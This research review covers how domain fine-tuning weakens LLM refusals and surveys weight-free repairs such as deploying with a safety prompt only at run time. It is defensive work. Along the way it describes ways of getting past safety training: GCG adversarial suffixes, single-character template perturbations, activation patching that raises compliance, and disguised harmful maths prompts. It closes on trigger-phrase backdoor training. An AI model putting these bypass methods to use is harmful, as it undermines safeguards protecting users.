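# Prompt templates, guard models and decoding as ways to restore safety after domain fine-tuning

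## Safety loss after domain fine-tuning and the points where it can be corrected

A chat model such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma goes through at least two rounds of training. Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then use example conversations, human ratings of alternative answers, or both to train it to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones. Because of this safety training, a released model will explain how insulin works but refuse to explain how to poison someone with it.

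Hospitals, banks and law firms often train a released model further on material from their own field. This domain fine-tuning makes the model better at answering the field's questions, but it also tends to make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. More safety training can restore the refusals, but it sometimes weakens the skill the model has just gained. This has led to interest in weight-free fixes, which are safety measures that leave the deployed model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged.

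### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat both gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers.

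Researchers only partly understand why domain fine-tuning weakens safety. The fine-tuning objective rewards only reproducing the new answers, so whichever weights carry refusal can drift. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, which would make it easy to disrupt.

Researchers have also studied the network's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. Harmful and harmless prompts produce different average activations, and the difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked a small set of these directions while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine similarity between the activations on harmful prompts and the original refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63. Over the same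 run, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer as scored by a stated judge, rose from 7% to 41%.

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with a medical version of it at a single layer. On harmful prompts, the layer's output along the refusal direction was roughly a quarter smaller in the medical model. Almost none of this drop came from changes to the layer's own weights; earlier layers were passing it a weaker signal. The comparison covers only one pair of models and 200 harmful prompts, but it suggests that the mechanism for refusing can survive fine-tuning and simply receive less input, which is encouraging for attempts to restore safety from outside the model.

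### Recent measurements

Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three harmless datasets: MedQA (medical exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenOrca (general instructions). They used LoRA, which saves compute by training small add-on matrices instead of the full weights, and then gave each model harmful requests from three public test sets.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on that task | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, DirectHarm4 | ASR, JailbreakBench |
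|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.2% | 35.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| GSM8K | 81.0% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| OpenOrca | 82.7% | 37.0% | 34.5% | 39.5% |

A model fine-tuned on medical exam questions complied with about a third of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning on arithmetic did the same damage, so the loss is not specific to medical data. The MedQA results do not include a score for the model before fine-tuning. The closest available baseline is the 7% at the start of the training run described above, which used the same original model on data that Asif and Amiri do not specify.

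Aliev and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful output on 4.0% of 700 test requests before fine-tuning. The rate averaged 22.4% across twelve versions, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. It was 8.6% for competition mathematics and 41.0% for the general instruction set OpenHermes. The highest rate was 41.7%, for a set of science exam questions called ARC, but another table in the same paper lists ARC at 8.6%, so the ranking of datasets is not very reliable.

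General test sets can also miss the harms that matter most in a model's field. Chhabra and colleagues tested publicly available medical, legal and financial models. The medical Llama-2 complied with none of 100 general harmful requests but with 28.8% of harmful medical ones. A financial version of Gemma-2 complied with 21% of the general requests and 71.8% of the harmful financial ones. They report no scores from before fine-tuning, so these results don't show how much safety each model lost. In *SafeTune* (2026), a credit-risk assistant was fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on generic tests fell by only 4 percentage points. However, it refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending, and 96% of its responses to them included justifications based on protected attributes such as sex or religion.

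Medical fine-tuning lowers safety in some tests and raises it in others. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations in Japanese, compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score drops from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion, a larger loss. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was unsafe 59.6 percentage points more often than its general counterpart, but Aloe-Beta, whose developers mixed safety examples into the medical data, was unsafe 35.8 points less often than its base model. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the opposite for the same two families, with UltraMedical safer after medical training and Aloe less safe. A developer therefore can't infer how safely a model will control a robot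 carer from how safely it answers medical queries, or the reverse.

### How much a single score can bear

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied the measurement of safety after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two small instruction-following models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, separately on Dolly and Alpaca, after removing safety-related questions and cutting each dataset to 14,624 pairs. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a further set of Llama runs described below, this produced 150 saved models.

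Each model then received the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 kinds of risk, including unqualified medical, legal and financial advice. A separate classifier counted how many requests the model fulfilled. The test was run with sampling switched off and again at temperature 0.7, which lets the model sometimes pick less likely tokens.

Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score in every combination, but the size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440 between models that any developer would describe identically. Scores varied somewhat even when the team retested the same model at temperature 0.7, and this variation was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

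This doesn't change the basic finding, but it makes many of the finer comparisons unreliable. A single run is enough to show a large effect. For example, Asif and Amiri's safety-preserving training method lowered ASR after MedQA from 33–38% to 4–5.2%, and no seed effect of the size Fraser and colleagues saw would account for that. But a five-point gap between two competing repairs, each run once, could easily be luck. The small differences between rows in the table above can't be relied on for the same reason, since Asif and Amiri report no repeat runs. Small test sets add further error. Chhabra and colleagues' 21% for the financial Gemma is based on 100 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about 8 points either way, before accounting for variation between seeds.

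Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. If the fine-tuning process itself caused the safety loss, this should have raised harmfulness as much as training on the human-written answers did, but harmfulness came out much lower. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than the original after one pass through the data and slightly less safe by the end of training. The loss of refusal therefore seems to come from new material in the training data, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of new content from that of new format, and it used only one very small model.

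Models that developers fine-tune through a provider's interface are a partial exception. When the same team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini this way, its harmfulness score went down. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning, which a hospital working with open weights would not get.

### Three measures that belong together

Attack success rate (ASR) depends on what the judge counts as success, and some judges count any response that isn't a refusal. Fraser and colleagues give an example in which both their models "fulfilled" a request for political insults to use on a mother-in-law. Mistral wrote actual abuse, which a toxicity classifier rated 0.899 out of 1, while Llama made a vague remark about the economy, rated 0.040. Both responses counted equally as successes. ASR is therefore mostly useless for comparing papers that use different judges and different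 prompts, and is better suited to before-and-after comparisons within one paper.

ASR also covers only harmful requests. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B reversed 14 of its 28 initially correct judgments when contradictory details were added to the case description. Such errors could injure a patient, but ASR doesn't count them because the requests were legitimate.

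Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which a model refuses a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, group both errors under "safety alignment drift". Fine-tuning can push a model toward either error, and so can a repair. Fraser and colleagues note that a model that refuses everything would get a perfect ASR. Chhabra and colleagues gave models 1,000 harmless instructions before and after several published repairs. One repair, a simple form of activation steering, would have scored very well on ASR alone, but it raised false refusals by 94 percentage points on average.

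The remaining drawback is skill regression, the loss of specialist ability when a model's safety is repaired. It needs measuring against the fine-tuned model before the repair, since a comparison with the original general model would miss most of the loss. Aliev and colleagues tested OneShot, a repair that retrains the fine-tuned model on a single safety example. On Llama-3-8B, it cut harmful output on their main test from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. Six of the twelve models kept nearly all their accuracy, while others fell sharply, including the ARC model, which dropped from 86.6% to 18.8%.

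A model can score well on any two of the three measures and badly on the third. Developers are most likely to report ASR and accuracy on a domain benchmark, but this pair can miss refusals of legitimate professional questions. A pharmacology exam question rarely sounds threatening, whereas a toxicologist's question about lethal doses does. A model could therefore pass the exam and refuse every criminal request, yet be useless to the toxicologist. Harmless everyday instructions like those Chhabra and colleagues used won't reveal this problem either, so the test has to include legitimate professional questions that sound harmful.

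### The path of a request

Weight-free fixes suit a setting where the developer wants the model to be safe and users can only send it messages through the developer's interface. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access for an attacker: to the training data, to the weights, to the channels that distribute add-on modules, and to a fine-tuning service. Users in this setting have none of these, though they can word their messages however they like. Most weight-free fixes would not stop someone with a copy of the weights, who could run the model without them.

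Suppose a pharmacy chain has deployed a fine-tuned model, and a user asks how to alter a prescription so that a pharmacist will accept it. The software first wraps the message in a prompt template, the fixed text and special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends. The template may include a system prompt with standing instructions, where the developer can add a safety prompt, an instruction to answer safely. In one variant, Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), the developer leaves the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and adds it at deployment.

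An input filter can check the message before the fine-tuned model runs. The filter is normally a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe according to a written list of hazards. If the guard model flags the prescription request, the user gets a standard refusal and the fine-tuned model never processes it.

If the message passes, the model turns it into activations. Each layer takes the vector for each token, adds the result of its own computation and sends the sum to the next layer. Activation steering changes these vectors. In its simplest form, it replaces a vector *x* with *x* + *αr*, where *r* is the refusal direction and *α* sets the size of the change. A fix can also read the activations without changing them and refuse suspicious prompts.

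The model turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which softmax converts into probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is exp(*zᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all tokens *j*. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Safety-steered decoding changes these probabilities before the software picks a token, for instance by making "I can't help" more likely than "First, take".

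An output filter can then check the finished answer, which was not available at any earlier stage. Because this check comes last, the developer must either hold the answer back until it is done or accept that the user may already have read part of the answer.

### What "no retraining" can mean

Papers in this area advertise repairs "without retraining", and the phrase covers three quite different arrangements.

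Some corrections edit the weights by direct calculation, with no gradient steps (the small repeated adjustments that make up ordinary training). Chhabra and colleagues' method adds a correction, computed from the original model's refusal direction, to selected weight matrices of the fine-tuned model. They accurately call it training-free, but it still changes the weights, so the developer deploys a different model from the one that passed the domain tests and has to run those tests again.

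In other cases, the deployed model stays unchanged and somebody has trained a helper, such as a guard model. Aliev and colleagues list the setup that Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, needs for each newly fine-tuned model as "none", which is true for the pharmacy chain because Meta has already done the training. Their own system attaches a small safety network to the fine-tuned model. A second network generates the safety network's weights in one pass, so setup for a new model takes no gradient steps. But they first had to fine-tune models on a range of datasets, train a safety network for each, and train the generator on the results. A developer whose original model isn't one of the two they covered would have to repeat all of this work.

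Under the strictest reading, the only training allowed is the domain fine-tuning itself. Steering with a direction computed from averages qualifies if the developer adds the direction at run time and doesn't write it into the weights. A safety prompt also qualifies, and adds only a few lines of text. PTST also requires control over the fine-tuning run, because the developer has to leave the safety prompt out at that stage.

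## Fine-tuning without a safety prompt and deploying with one

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model chooses a prompt template twice, once for the training examples and once for deployment. Developers commonly use the same template both times, because models usually do best on inputs that look like their training data. A developer who cares about safety might therefore include a safety prompt in both. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that this can leave the model less safe than using no safety prompt at either stage. The paper's proposed method, PTST, uses the safety prompt only at deployment and gave much better results.

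### The procedure

1. The developer picks a plain template for fine-tuning. For Llama 2, this consists of the markers that open and close the user's turn, with the user's question between them and no instructions about safety.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on the domain data in this template, using whatever training settings they would have used anyway.
3. At deployment, the developer switches to a template that also contains a safety prompt. The service inserts it automatically, so users can't leave it out.

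Most of the tests used the safety prompt that Meta published with Llama 2. It contains about 80 words of instructions to answer helpfully "while being safe", avoid harmful or illegal content, and not make things up. The only overhead at run time is processing these extra words with every request.

Lyu and colleagues point out that Meta had already done something similar in Llama 2's original safety training. Meta had the model generate safe answers with a safety prompt, trained it on those answers without the prompt, and then ran its published evaluations with a safety prompt. Llama 2 may therefore be an unusually favourable model for PTST.

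### The grid of templates and the judge

Lyu and colleagues compared five prompt templates on Llama-2-7b-chat. Two lack the markers for the user's turn, so the model treats the prompt as ordinary text to continue. The other three have the markers: a plain chat template, the same template with Meta's safety prompt added, and a chat version of the Alpaca project's template, which opens with a sentence saying that a task description follows. The team fine-tuned a separate model with each template, then tested all of these models and the original under all five.

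For harmful requests they used AdvBench, a public set of 520 direct requests for dangerous help, and DirectHarm4, which they wrote because some fine-tuned models looked safe on AdvBench but still complied with certain kinds of request. DirectHarm4 has 100 requests each about malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Models complied most readily in these four areas, out of about ten, so DirectHarm4 probably gives a higher ASR than a balanced sample of harms would. None of the requests uses a trick, and a safety-trained model should refuse them all. The ASR depends heavily on the test set. Llama 2 fine-tuned on school mathematics and deployed with the same plain chat template had an ASR of 0.26% on AdvBench and 11.00% on DirectHarm4.

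GPT-4 rated each response from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (very harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. This should exclude most of the vague, useless replies that the judge in Fraser and colleagues' study counted as harmful. However, it also counts answers rated 4 as safe, so a looser standard would give higher attack success rates.

The team also used only fine-tuning data that makes the model better at something. This ruled out Alpaca, one of the datasets in the original demonstration by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca cut its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction-following, from 82.92% to about 26.5%, so a developer would have little reason to deploy the resulting model.

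### Llama 2 on school mathematics

In the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K for six passes through the data and repeated each run with three seeds. The table covers the three chat templates. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy followed by ASR on DirectHarm4, both in percent.

| Fine-tuning template | Deployed with plain chat | Deployed with Alpaca chat | Deployed with safety prompt |
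|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 20.32 / 2.75 | 20.62 / 4.75 | 6.52 / 0.00 |
| Plain chat | 33.39 / 11.00 | 24.74 / 20.50 | 30.00 / 1.08 |
| Alpaca chat | 15.57 / 8.08 | 33.08 / 46.42 | 21.76 / 1.00 |
| Safety prompt | 31.59 / 6.83 | 31.01 / 18.92 | 33.51 / 18.08 |

With the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and deployment, the model answered 33.51% of the maths problems correctly and complied with 18.08% of the harmful requests, or about 72 of 400. With the prompt only at deployment, it answered 30.00% of the problems correctly and complied with 1.08% of the harmful requests, or about 4 of 400. The standard deviation of the compliance rate across seeds was 2.49 points with the prompt in both stages and 0.12 points with it only at deployment, so seed variation of the kind that Fraser and colleagues found can't explain the gap in compliance.

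The untuned model with the safety prompt had an ASR of 0.00%, so PTST nearly restores the model's original level of safety. The exact figures are slightly uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 0.75% for the untuned model, 1.83% for PTST and 15.75% for the safety prompt in both stages. The largest discrepancy is about nine requests, and the ranking stays the same.

Fine-tuning with the plain chat template raised accuracy from 20.32% to 33.39%, and PTST keeps about three quarters of that gain. Of the four training templates, only the plain chat template combined a low ASR with most of the accuracy gain. A model trained with the Alpaca chat template and deployed with the safety prompt was just as safe as one trained with the plain chat template, but its accuracy was 21.76%, about one point higher than the untuned model's in the Alpaca template. The two templates without turn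 markers also gave very low ASRs (0.42% and 0.08%), with accuracy near 24%.

The safety prompt also cut the untuned model's accuracy from 20.32% to 6.52%. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, which uses a fixed text pattern to extract a number from each answer and could miss correct answers in an unexpected format. But the prompt probably also makes the model less helpful. In 2023, Meta stopped including it by default in the official Llama 2 code, trading some safety for helpfulness. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so it's unknown from their results how many legitimate questions a PTST model would refuse.

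A developer could also try to limit the damage by fine-tuning for less time. Lyu and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy and ASR at several points between one and six passes through GSM8K. When the fine-tuning and deployment templates matched, accuracy and ASR generally rose together, so stopping early made the model safer but less accurate. With PTST, the ASR stayed low throughout. PTST also gave a lower ASR for similar accuracy when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each of three sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from Orca-Math, a larger collection of maths word problems.

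### What the safety prompt does without PTST

A safety prompt made all three models in the study safer even before fine-tuning, so some of PTST's apparent benefit would appear without changing the template between fine-tuning and deployment. The prompt's effect on the untuned models gives a rough estimate of how much. The next table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, in percent. The PTST column is for models fine-tuned with the plain chat template.

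| Model and fine-tuning data | Untuned, no safety prompt | Untuned, safety prompt | Fine-tuned, prompt at neither stage | Fine-tuned, prompt at both stages | PTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 2.75 | 0.00 | 11.00 | 18.08 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 2.75 | 0.75 | 36.25 | 21.50 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2, ChatDoctor | 4.50 | 1.05 | 3.05 | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 27.25 | 0.75 | 22.75 | 27.00 | 4.50 |
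| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 50.00 | 4.50 | 77.25 | 48.00 | 19.00 |

The clearest case is GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before fine-tuning, the safety prompt lowered its ASR from 27.25% to 0.75%. With the prompt at deployment, the ASR was 27.00% after fine-tuning with the prompt in every training example, but 4.50% after fine-tuning without it. So for this model, PTST mainly preserves protection that the prompt already gave. Fine-tuning also added little skill for PTST to preserve, as accuracy with PTST was 72.40%, compared with 71.11% for the untuned model under the plain template.

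Comparing two fine-tuned models that both have the safety prompt at deployment isolates the effect of PTST. Comparing PTST with a model that has no safety prompt at all would also count the effect of the prompt itself. For Mistral, the first comparison is 48.00% against 19.00%, and the second is 77.25% against 19.00%. By the first comparison, PTST helps in every row of the table.

Changing the template without adding any safety text has mixed results. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on GSM8K with the safety prompt, and removing the prompt at deployment lowered the ASR from 18.08% to 6.83%. But the same change raised the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.00% to 36.25% and that of Mistral from 48.00% to 74.00%. For Llama 2, switching from plain chat in training to Alpaca chat at deployment also raised the ASR. A mismatch between templates is therefore not generally protective, and PTST relies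 on the safety prompt as well as the mismatch. The reasons for this are still partly unclear.

PTST's weakest result was on Mistral. The tuned model still gave harmful answers about four times as often as the untuned model with the same prompt, though its accuracy of 51.55% was almost identical to the 51.86% it reached with the prompt in both stages. Mistral was much safer when it was trained with a bare "Question" and "Answer" format and no turn markers, then deployed with the safety prompt. Its ASR was then 5.75% and its accuracy 49.36%. On Llama 2, however, the same format had lost much of the accuracy gain. No training template was best for both models, so a developer would have to try several.

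OpenOrca gave better results. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 600,000 of its general instructions and tested it on ARC, a collection of science exam questions. The PTST model scored 66.04% on the easy set and 46.84% on the challenging set, compared with 52.95% and 40.53% for the model with the safety prompt in both stages, and it was also safer. This result comes from a single run, as do the GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral results. They repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds only for Llama 2 on GSM8K.

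### The medical test

ChatDoctor is a set of 100,000 real patient-doctor conversations from an online consultation website. It is the only medical data in the study and gives the weakest evidence for PTST, because Llama 2 lost so little safety on it. The plain template here gave the model the role of a doctor, and fine-tuning with it lowered the DirectHarm4 ASR from 4.50% to 3.05%. The ASR rose from 1.05% to 3.75% with the safety prompt in both stages, but only to 1.50% with PTST, a difference of about 9 requests out of 400. The team sampled five sets of answers from each model and found standard deviations of around 0.6 points, but these don't include the variation between training runs. On AdvBench, the ASR was 1.71% with the prompt in both stages and 0.04% with PTST, against 0.00% before fine-tuning.

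The measure of medical helpfulness is also weak. Lyu and colleagues used BERTScore, which passes the model's answer and a human doctor's answer through another language model (RoBERTa-large) and compares the resulting vectors. Across 1,000 patient questions, the average rose from about 0.825 before fine-tuning to 0.846 after it, with or without PTST. PTST therefore didn't stop the model from learning to write more like the doctors, but the scores don't establish that its advice was right. An answer with the doctor's phrasing and the wrong dose could score well, while correct advice in different words could score worse. Neither set of harmful requests was written with medicine in mind, so the ChatDoctor experiment would have missed a problem like the one Chhabra and colleagues found in a medical Llama 2, which was unsafe only on medical requests.

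### Other safety prompts

The safety prompt doesn't have to use Meta's wording. Lyu and colleagues also tried two published defences that change the template. Self-Reminder puts a safety instruction before the user's message and another after it. In-context Defense opens the conversation with an example in which someone asks how to make a bomb and the model refuses, and it includes no instruction. The figures give accuracy and then DirectHarm4 ASR for Llama 2 fine-tuned on GSM8K.

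| Safety prompt at deployment | Same prompt in fine-tuning | Plain chat in fine-tuning (PTST) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 33.51 / 18.08 | 30.00 / 1.08 |
| Self-Reminder | 30.07 / 21.50 | 31.26 / 0.17 |
| In-context Defense | 30.18 / 27.58 | 28.86 / 0.42 |

Self-Reminder with PTST worked best, with the lowest ASR of the three and slightly higher accuracy than Meta's prompt. The team also tested a shortened version of Meta's prompt and the MPT chat models' default prompt, whose two short sentences introduce a conversation with an AI assistant and describe its answers as helpful and honest. On both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, safety dropped significantly when the prompt was used in both fine-tuning and deployment, but held up with PTST.

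Lyu and colleagues concluded that a developer who has already fine-tuned a model with one safety prompt can't easily restore its safety by deploying it with a different one. Llama 2 fine-tuned with Meta's prompt and deployed with Self-Reminder had an ASR of 6.92%, and the reverse order gave 10.08%. The model fine-tuned with Meta's prompt and deployed with In-context Defense was a partial exception, with an ASR of only 1.58% and accuracy of 32.17%. That is close to PTST on safety and slightly better on accuracy. This combination would be worth trying because it doesn't require repeating the fine-tuning, although the result covers only one model and one dataset.

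### Safety examples and disguised requests

Another common remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses to GSM8K and fine-tuned Llama 2 again. This worked very well on requests of the same type. With the plain chat template and no safety prompt in both stages, the ASR on DirectHarm4 fell from 11.00% to 0.25%. With the safety prompt in both stages, it fell from 15.75% to 2.50%. Maths accuracy in that setup was 34.27%, so the extra examples did no visible harm to it. PTST gave an ASR of 0.75%, a smaller benefit than it had without the added examples.

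The safety examples were mostly single-sentence demands, as are the requests in AdvBench and DirectHarm4. To test something less familiar, the team had GPT-4 write GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that begin like a GSM8K problem and end with a harmful request. In one example, a man is working out how many packs of beer to buy for a party, and the final question asks how he should write a post urging his friends to hold a drunk-driving competition. The untuned model gave harmful answers to 4 of the 100 prompts without the safety prompt and to none with it. The fine-tuned models did worse:

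| Fine-tuning template, then deployment template | GSM8K only | GSM8K with safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, plain chat | 22 | 14 |
| Safety prompt, safety prompt | 38 | 12 |
| Plain chat, safety prompt (PTST) | 5 | 4 |
| Alpaca chat, safety prompt (PTST) | 1 | 1 |

PTST alone did better than safety examples alone. This matters for domain models because their users' harmful requests may well resemble the fine-tuning data. For a medical model, this could be a dangerous request phrased as an ordinary patient's question, and a general collection of refusals might not include anything like it. However, every GSM-Danger prompt asks for roughly the same thing, a social media post that encourages dangerous behaviour, and each figure comes from one run, so the gap between 12 and 4 could be partly luck.

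PTST protected the model less well against an automated attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. Lyu and colleagues tested 100 JailbreakBench requests with strings that other researchers had already computed for the original Llama 2. With the safety prompt, the original model complied with 2% of them. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with the plain chat template, the model complied with 36.67% when deployed with that same template and 15.00% when deployed with the safety prompt, as PTST prescribes.

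### Newer models

All three models in the study date from 2023. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran PTST on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, and Gemma-3-4B, from 2025, as one of the baselines for its training method of the same name. In its scenario, a customer uploads 1,000 examples to a fine-tuning service, and 5% to 25% of them are deliberately harmful. The rest teach an ordinary task, by default labelling short texts as positive or negative. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' responses to 1,000 harmful requests, and the table averages the results over the different shares of harmful data.

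| Model | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, PTST | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, PTST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.36% | 11.70% | 94.29% | 93.39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.06% | 16.26% | 94.73% | 93.97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.52% | 9.82% | 95.27% | 95.00% |

PTST greatly lowered the ASR on all three models. When Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on GSM8K, PTST lowered the ASR from 33.22% to 6.84% and accuracy from 60.00% to 57.40%, a drop in accuracy similar to Llama 2's. PTST was less effective with more harmful data. In the default task, Gemma's ASR with PTST rose from 3.70% with 5% harmful examples to 19.70% with 25%. SafeGrad kept the ASR at around 4% throughout, but it changes the training and needs a set of safety examples.

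Yi and colleagues tested a different case from Lyu and colleagues, because all their training sets contained harmful examples. A hospital that fine-tunes on its own clean records faces an easier problem, and PTST's low ASR with 5% harmful examples is a good sign for it. Yi and colleagues don't report scores for the untuned models with the safety prompt, or for models both fine-tuned and deployed with it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the prompt alone.

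PTST also depends on whoever runs the model to add the safety prompt, which nobody can ensure once the model is free to download. For this reason, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They retrain a small reasoning model for safety with the safety prompt and test it without the prompt.

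## Why the change of prompt works and where it fails

Lyu and colleagues call their understanding of PTST "quite limited". They suggest that a model can carry a skill from one template to another while still following the safety instructions in the new one, but they don't know how this works inside the model. Their results and some work by other groups narrow the possible explanations.

### Habits tied to the training format

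PTST was based on the idea that the behavior a model learns in fine-tuning is tied to the format of the training examples. Even harmless questions and answers can teach a model to comply with any request, and it should do so most when the prompt looks like the training data.

The maths scores suggest that the effects of fine-tuning depend on the prompt template. Llama 2 fine-tuned on GSM8K in the Alpaca chat template got much better at the problems in that template but worse at them in the plain chat template. Harmful compliance can also be much higher in the training template. After fine-tuning in the version of the Alpaca template without turn markers, the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 was 57.50% in that template and 4.92% in plain chat.

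In other cases the damage spread well beyond the training format. The model fine-tuned in plain chat had an ASR of 11.00% in that format, but in the two templates without turn markers its ASR rose from 11.75% and 16.25% before fine-tuning to 34.08% and 33.50% after. If harmful compliance were strictly tied to the training format, those two rates would barely have changed. Format therefore explains part of the pattern, but not why adding a safety prompt protects the model much more reliably than other changes of template.

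### Refusal and the end of the template

A second possibility is that refusal depends on the template's own tokens. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied the template tokens between the user's message and the answer, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so these are the first template tokens it can process with the message available.

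The team paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length and compared how six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families processed them. On harmful requests, many attention heads (the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier tokens) shifted their attention from the message to the closing template tokens. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B shifted from the word "tea" in the message to "assistant" in the template.

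Attention to a token doesn't prove that a model depends on it, so the researchers also copied internal values from the processing of a harmless request into that of a harmful one. They used a linear probe to estimate whether the model was about to comply. Copying values at the closing template tokens moved this estimate strongly toward compliance, even with only a few heads changed, while copying them at the message's own tokens had much less effect. When they made the same kind of change while the models wrote full answers, harmful compliance rose about as much as under specialised jailbreak attacks, or more, even though the request's wording was unchanged.

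*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) shows more simply that adding one space to the end of the template can get around a model's safety training. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that the untuned Llama 2 was less safe in the templates that lacked turn markers.

However, this can't be the whole explanation of PTST. In Llama 2's template, Meta's safety prompt comes before the user's message, so the closing tokens are the same in fine-tuning and deployment. The safety prompt can still influence those tokens and might strengthen the signal of harm they collect. Leong and colleagues didn't test this, because their analysis excluded the part of the template before the message and they used models without domain fine-tuning. The position of the safety text also seems to matter little. Self-Reminder puts part of its text after the message and In-context Defense puts all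 of it before, but the two did about equally well with PTST.

### What fine-tuning does to the safety prompt

The remaining explanation is that earlier training taught the model to be more careful when it sees a safety prompt. Fine-tuning with that prompt before thousands of ordinary maths answers may teach the model to ignore it, so leaving the prompt out of the fine-tuning data may preserve the model's caution.

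GPT-3.5 Turbo was no safer with the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and deployment than with no safety prompt at either stage.

The table shows results from the tests that swapped one safety prompt for another. The values are the ASR on DirectHarm4, in percent, for Llama 2 fine-tuned on GSM8K.

| Prompt in fine-tuning | Deployed with Meta's prompt | Deployed with Self-Reminder | Deployed with In-context Defense |
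|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Meta's prompt | 18.08 | 6.92 | 1.58 |
| Self-Reminder | 10.08 | 21.50 | 3.08 |
| In-context Defense | 5.33 | 3.00 | 27.58 |

Each prompt worked worst when the model had been fine-tuned with that same prompt. The damage also carried over to the other prompts, especially similar ones. Meta's prompt and Self-Reminder are both written instructions, and swapping one for the other left the ASR at 7–10%. In-context Defense is an example of a refusal, and swaps involving it left the ASR at 1.6–5.3%. We would expect this pattern if fine-tuning weakens the model's response to a particular kind of prompt. However, the evidence comes from only one model and one dataset, and the standard deviations for the swapped prompts run from 0.7 to 1.9 points.

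The MPT models' default prompt also worked with PTST, although it asks only for helpful and honest answers. The prompt may not need to mention safety, as long as it resembles the prompts used in the model's original safety training.

### Safety examples behind a secret prefix

*BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) deliberately trains a model to refuse harmful requests when its prompt contains a chosen phrase. The method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears.

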